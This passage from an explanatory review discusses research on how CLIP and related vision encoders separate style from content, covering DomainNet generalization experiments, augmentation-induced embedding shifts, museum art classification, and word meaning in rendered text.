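*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* reports a finer version of this experiment, using the domains of DomainNet. The researchers chose 15 test objects, including a banana, a lion, a penguin and a saxophone. Every training set contained photographs of all the objects, but the sets differed in whether they also included the test style, and with which objects. The model had to name the 15 objects in the test style, choosing from all 345 DomainNet classes.

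The table shows average accuracy over three training runs. "Other objects" are the 330 classes outside the test:

| Training images besides photographs | Clipart | Painting | Sketch | Quick doodle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3% | 34.1% | 19.5% | 0.8% |
| Every style except the test style | 27.4% | 33.8% | 30.1% | 4.8% |
| Other objects in the test style | 17.1% | 31.4% | 19.2% | 2.0% |
| Other objects in the test style, and every other style | 27.6% | 34.6% | 28.1% | 1.7% |
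| The same, plus the test objects in the test style | 36.6% | 41.8% | 44.3% | 51.5% |

Training on a variety of other styles helped the model with sketches and clipart but made no difference to paintings. This may be because many DomainNet paintings are about as detailed as photographs, so the model may already have learned from the photographs most of what it could transfer to paintings.

The third row is more surprising. Although the model had seen sketches of 330 other objects and photographs of penguins, it was no better at recognising a sketched penguin than a model that had seen no DomainNet sketches at all. The researchers suspected that it had learned to associate sketches with the 330 objects, so it would tend to give a sketched penguin one of those names, much as the probe in the first example calls every guitar a photograph.

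To test this, the researchers replaced the DomainNet sketches with sketches of objects that were not among the 345 possible answers. Accuracy on the test sketches rose from 19.2% to 27.1% when the other training images were all photographs, and from 28.1% to 36.9% when they included the other styles. The new sketches came from a different collection, which could explain part of the gain. But in another experiment, accuracy mostly rose as the researchers removed more of the overlapping classes and left the rest of the set unchanged. So both the combinations in the training data and the number of sketches matter.

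The paper also concludes that a model can do worse after seeing part of a style than after seeing none of it, but the evidence for this is less consistent. With all the other styles present, adding part of the test style lowered accuracy on sketches by 2 points and raised it on clipart by 0.2. When SigLIP's loss function was used, accuracy fell on clipart and rose on sketches. In most of these comparisons, seeing the style with other objects made little difference.

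Another check supports the finding about web data. The model that had seen no extra styles named 19.6% of the sketched test objects with ImageNet-Captions as the source of photographs, and 48.3% with CC12M, a larger web collection. CC12M contains many sketches and clipart images, so its "photographs only" condition wasn't limited to photographs.

### When the final vectors look alike but the model still fails

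The separation fails most clearly on quick doodles. A model trained on doodles of 330 objects correctly named 50.7% of the doodles of those objects, but only 1.7% of the doodles of the 15 test objects, which it had not seen as doodles.

Half of the training captions named the style, for example "a doodle of a lion", which might have led the model to represent doodles separately from other pictures. So the researchers trained another model on captions that never named the style. Its final vectors for doodles overlapped much more with those for other pictures, but its accuracy on the test objects was only 0.7%.

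They next compared the neurons that the model used to name the same object in different styles. For each object and style, they identified a circuit, made up of the neurons with the largest effect on the answer and the strongest connections between them. On a measure of graph similarity, the circuits for doodles scored 0.218 against those for other styles, while the other styles averaged 0.268. The intermediate vectors for doodles were also less similar to those for the other styles.

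The paper concludes that a model has to share features and circuits across styles before its final layer to handle new combinations of style and content. The results fit that conclusion, but the evidence is a correlation that depends largely on one unusual style, and nobody forced the model to share circuits and then measured whether it improved. The experiment does show that style and content can look well arranged in a model's final vectors even when the model can't handle new combinations, which is a reason to test a style subspace on combinations missing from training as well as on new images.

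### How far ordinary edits move CLIP's vectors

Cropping, blurring and changing the colours of a photograph alter its appearance less than turning it into a doodle does. *Embedding Shift Dissection on CLIP*, a workshop paper by Dahal, Murad and Rahimi that appears in CVPR's *Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision* (2025), concerns the effect of such augmentations on CLIP's vectors. The shift that an augmentation causes is

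$$d = f(\tilde{x}) - f(x)$$

where $f$ is the encoder, $x$ is the original picture and $\tilde{x}$ is the altered one. With all vectors scaled to length 1, a cosine of 0.95 between the two pictures corresponds to a shift of length $\sqrt{2 - 2 \times 0.95}$, or about 0.32.

The length alone doesn't show whether the shift matters. If $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the vectors of two captions, the augmentation changes the gap between their scores by

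$$d \cdot (t_1 - t_2)$$

Moving the image vector perpendicular to $t_1 - t_2$ does not change which caption scores higher, however far it moves, but a short shift in another direction can if the gap between the scores is small. In the earlier example of a Post-Impressionist painting, the caption for academic art scored only 0.004 higher than the correct one. A slight blur or change of colour could reverse that order without affecting a choice between "cat" and "guitar", where the gap is usually larger. Style labels with close alternatives may therefore be less stable than object names, even if an edit moves the vector by the same amount.

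If the shift is the same for every picture, a researcher can subtract it from all the vectors to restore them. But the direction of Lee and colleagues' texture edits depended heavily on the scene, so a correction learned on one scene may not work on another.

### Paintings from a museum

Real paintings remove the traces that stylisation algorithms leave behind, but they bring back the correlations between style, subject and artist.

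*Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?* tested nine versions of CLIP on 1,521 paintings and drawings from the National Gallery of Art in Washington. These are the results for the version that takes images 336 pixels square:

| Task | Correct answer ranked first | Correct answer in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Match the picture to a summary of its museum description | 81.4% | 97.4% |
| Match the picture to a caption naming its style | 45.7% | 83.1% |

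The other versions ranked the correct style first between 31.6% and 40.0% of the time. About 1,260 of the works have a style label, and 286 of them are Baroque, so always answering "Baroque" would score about 23%. CLIP's vectors therefore contain information that predicts style in real art, though the top-ranked label is often wrong.

The difference between 81.4% and 45.7% does not cleanly compare content with style, because ChatGPT wrote the summaries from the museum's descriptions and was told to keep the subject, style and period. One published summary names Vincent van Gogh. CLIP could use any of these clues to find the right summary, whereas the style captions gave it only one. The abstract lists historical period among the properties evaluated, but the main text has no separate test of it.

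Many of the style errors were between related movements, such as Impressionism and Post-Impressionism or Baroque and Rococo. "Academic" was a fallback label for several kinds of representational painting. Some of these errors may come from the reference labels, since the art historians who worked with Limpijankit and colleagues agreed with one another only moderately.

The study also used AI-Pastiche, a set of 953 paintings by 12 image generators working from 73 prompts. The same version of CLIP identified the intended style 48.7% of the time, slightly more often than for the museum works. The researchers did not find the imitations convincing, and they suggest that CLIP's labels match the prompts because many generators use CLIP during training or generation and so share its biases. If that is right, success on generated pictures is poor evidence that a style representation will work on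 real ones.

People had already rated how well each generated picture followed its prompt, including its style. CLIP's scores correlated with the average ratings at 0.437 at most, while one person's ratings correlated with another's at about 0.7. Combining CLIP's scores with people's scores for visible defects, such as extra fingers, raised the correlation to 0.497, which suggests that CLIP's scores did not reflect some of the defects.

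A linear regression on CLIP's vectors also failed to predict the defect scores, with an $R^2$ close to 0. That is weaker evidence that the information is absent, because the set has 953 pictures and each vector in this version of CLIP has 768 numbers, which left very little data for each weight. Extra fingers may also leave a signal in the patch vectors that is lost in the final image vector.

Newer models may do better, since Qwen3 named styles far more accurately than LLaVA-1.5 in experiments by Limpijankit and colleagues. But those experiments used only five styles and different collections, so they don't show how much Qwen3 would improve on CLIP's 45.7%. They also didn't include the comparison with human ratings or the test for defects.

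### When a small change of form changes the content

Slightly changing the lines in a picture of a cat usually doesn't change what it shows, but slightly changing the lines in a written word can change its meaning. Changing one letter turns "cat" into "cot", while printing "cat" in another typeface changes nearly every edge and keeps the meaning. An encoder that separates form from meaning should place "cat" in two typefaces close together and "cot" farther away. It should also place "petrol" near "gasoline", although the two words look nothing alike.

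Wang and Ma (2025), in *Textural or Textual*, built a set of word pairs to test this. Synonyms share a meaning but look different, and paronyms look similar but differ in meaning. They measured each layer's intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways in which its vectors vary. (Points on a curved line in a room have three coordinates but an intrinsic dimension of 1.)

In the later layers, the intrinsic dimension fell and accuracy on meaning rose, but most of this improvement in accuracy came from telling similar spellings apart. Wang and Ma found clear differences in meaning only in the final block, and they describe the words in most earlier layers as visual textures. In a lay summary, they add that fine-tuning this last part of the model made it better at distinguishing meaningful words from meaningless patterns.

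Other evidence points to late layers. *Dyslexify* identifies attention heads in the second half of CLIP's layers that carry information about written words to the CLS token. Removing these heads improved performance by up to 22% on a test with misleading text in the images.

A newer experiment suggests that some information about meaning appears earlier. Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, rendered 1,481 words and names on 96 photographs, using six typefaces and varying the size, colour and position. For each word $w$, they averaged the difference between its image and a control:

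$$\hat{\tau}_w = \frac{1}{96}\sum_{s=1}^{96}\left[f(x_s \oplus w) - f(x_s \oplus \tilde{w}_s)\right]$$

Here $x_s \oplus w$ is photograph $s$ with the word on it. In the control, a scrambled patch $\tilde{w}_s$ of the same colour replaces the letters. The subtraction removes most of the effect of the background, and averaging reduces the effect of the typeface. They then subtracted the average over the whole vocabulary and looked for each word's ten nearest neighbours.

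| Model | Capital found for a country | Synonym found | Word with one letter changed found |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B | 55% | 20% | 85% |
| DINOv3-H | 60% | 6% | 61% |
| DINOv3-7B | 60% | 10% | 62% |
| DINOv2-G | 0% | 1% | 37% |
| Untrained vision transformer | 2% | 1% | 33% |

The untrained network's 33% shows how much comes from overlap between the letter shapes. Overlap can't explain the capitals, because "germany" and "berlin" look no more alike than random words. DINOv3 learned from images alone, so it must have learned the link between country and capital from what appeared in them.

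In CLIP-B and the two large DINOv3 models, nouns began to group by category, such as animals or food, from the middle layers onwards. Gjølbye and colleagues found the link between countries and capitals only at the last two depths they measured. So broad categories may emerge gradually while more specific relations appear late. But the two studies used different words and measures, which may also explain some of the difference.

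Even at the end, spelling mattered more than meaning. More often than not, all the vision models placed a word closer to one that differed by a single letter than to a synonym. The signal for meaning was also weak in any single image. With four renderings of each word instead of 96, DINOv3-H found about 2% of synonyms.

Changes of form affect generative models as well. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) reports that, of more than 20 vision-language models, many did worse when given the same text as an image, and that the gap widened when the rendering was harder to read. *Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025) reports that models lack people's ability to read cut, overlapped or distorted writing. In both cases, the content stays the same for a human reader, but the model's answer depends on the form of the writing.

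### Which checks the published studies pass

A claim that style and content are robustly separate should hold with several random seeds, a second stylisation method, pictures made by people, other prompts and another model family. Here is how some of the main studies compare on three of these checks:

| Study | Second stylisation method | Styles made by people | Another model family |
|---|---|---|---|
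| University of Toronto style probe | No | No | Yes, five encoders |
| Saha and colleagues | Partly, using cue-conflict images | No | Yes, but none trained on language, and ResNet-50 showed little separation |
| Deng and colleagues | No | No | Yes, with large differences |
| Limpijankit and colleagues | Not needed | Yes | Partly, since the historians examined only Qwen3's concepts |
| Mayilvahanan and colleagues | Not needed | Yes | No |
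| *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* | Not needed | Yes | Partly, three encoder designs trained as CLIP models |
| *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?* | Not needed | Yes | No, nine versions of CLIP |

The studies that measure style most directly inside a model mostly use artificial styles. Studies that use human-made pictures mostly measure the model's answers instead. Limpijankit and colleagues come closest to measuring style inside a model with human-made pictures, but their concepts mix style with content.

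Random seeds affect small differences most. In the DomainNet experiment, the reported variation across three runs reached 2 points for sketches, the same size as the apparent harm from seeing part of the style. The 8.8-point gain from sketches of unrelated objects is much larger.

Changing the prompt can change the result even when the model and pictures stay the same. Gavrikov and colleagues replaced the words "shape" and "texture" in their instructions with synonyms from a thesaurus and found that the shape bias varied. "Pattern", which the thesaurus lists under both words, tended to push models towards texture. Some of the other synonyms, such as "taste" for texture, make little sense for a picture. Deng and colleagues' published examples of style steering all use the same prompt, so they don't show whether different wording would change the result.

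Of the seven studies in the table, only the DomainNet experiment tests the model on pairings of style and subject that were left out of training, where each style and subject had appeared separately. It measures whether the model can name the object. A matching test for style would train a probe on images that include engravings and guitars but no engraved guitars, then check whether the probe classifies an engraved guitar as an engraving.
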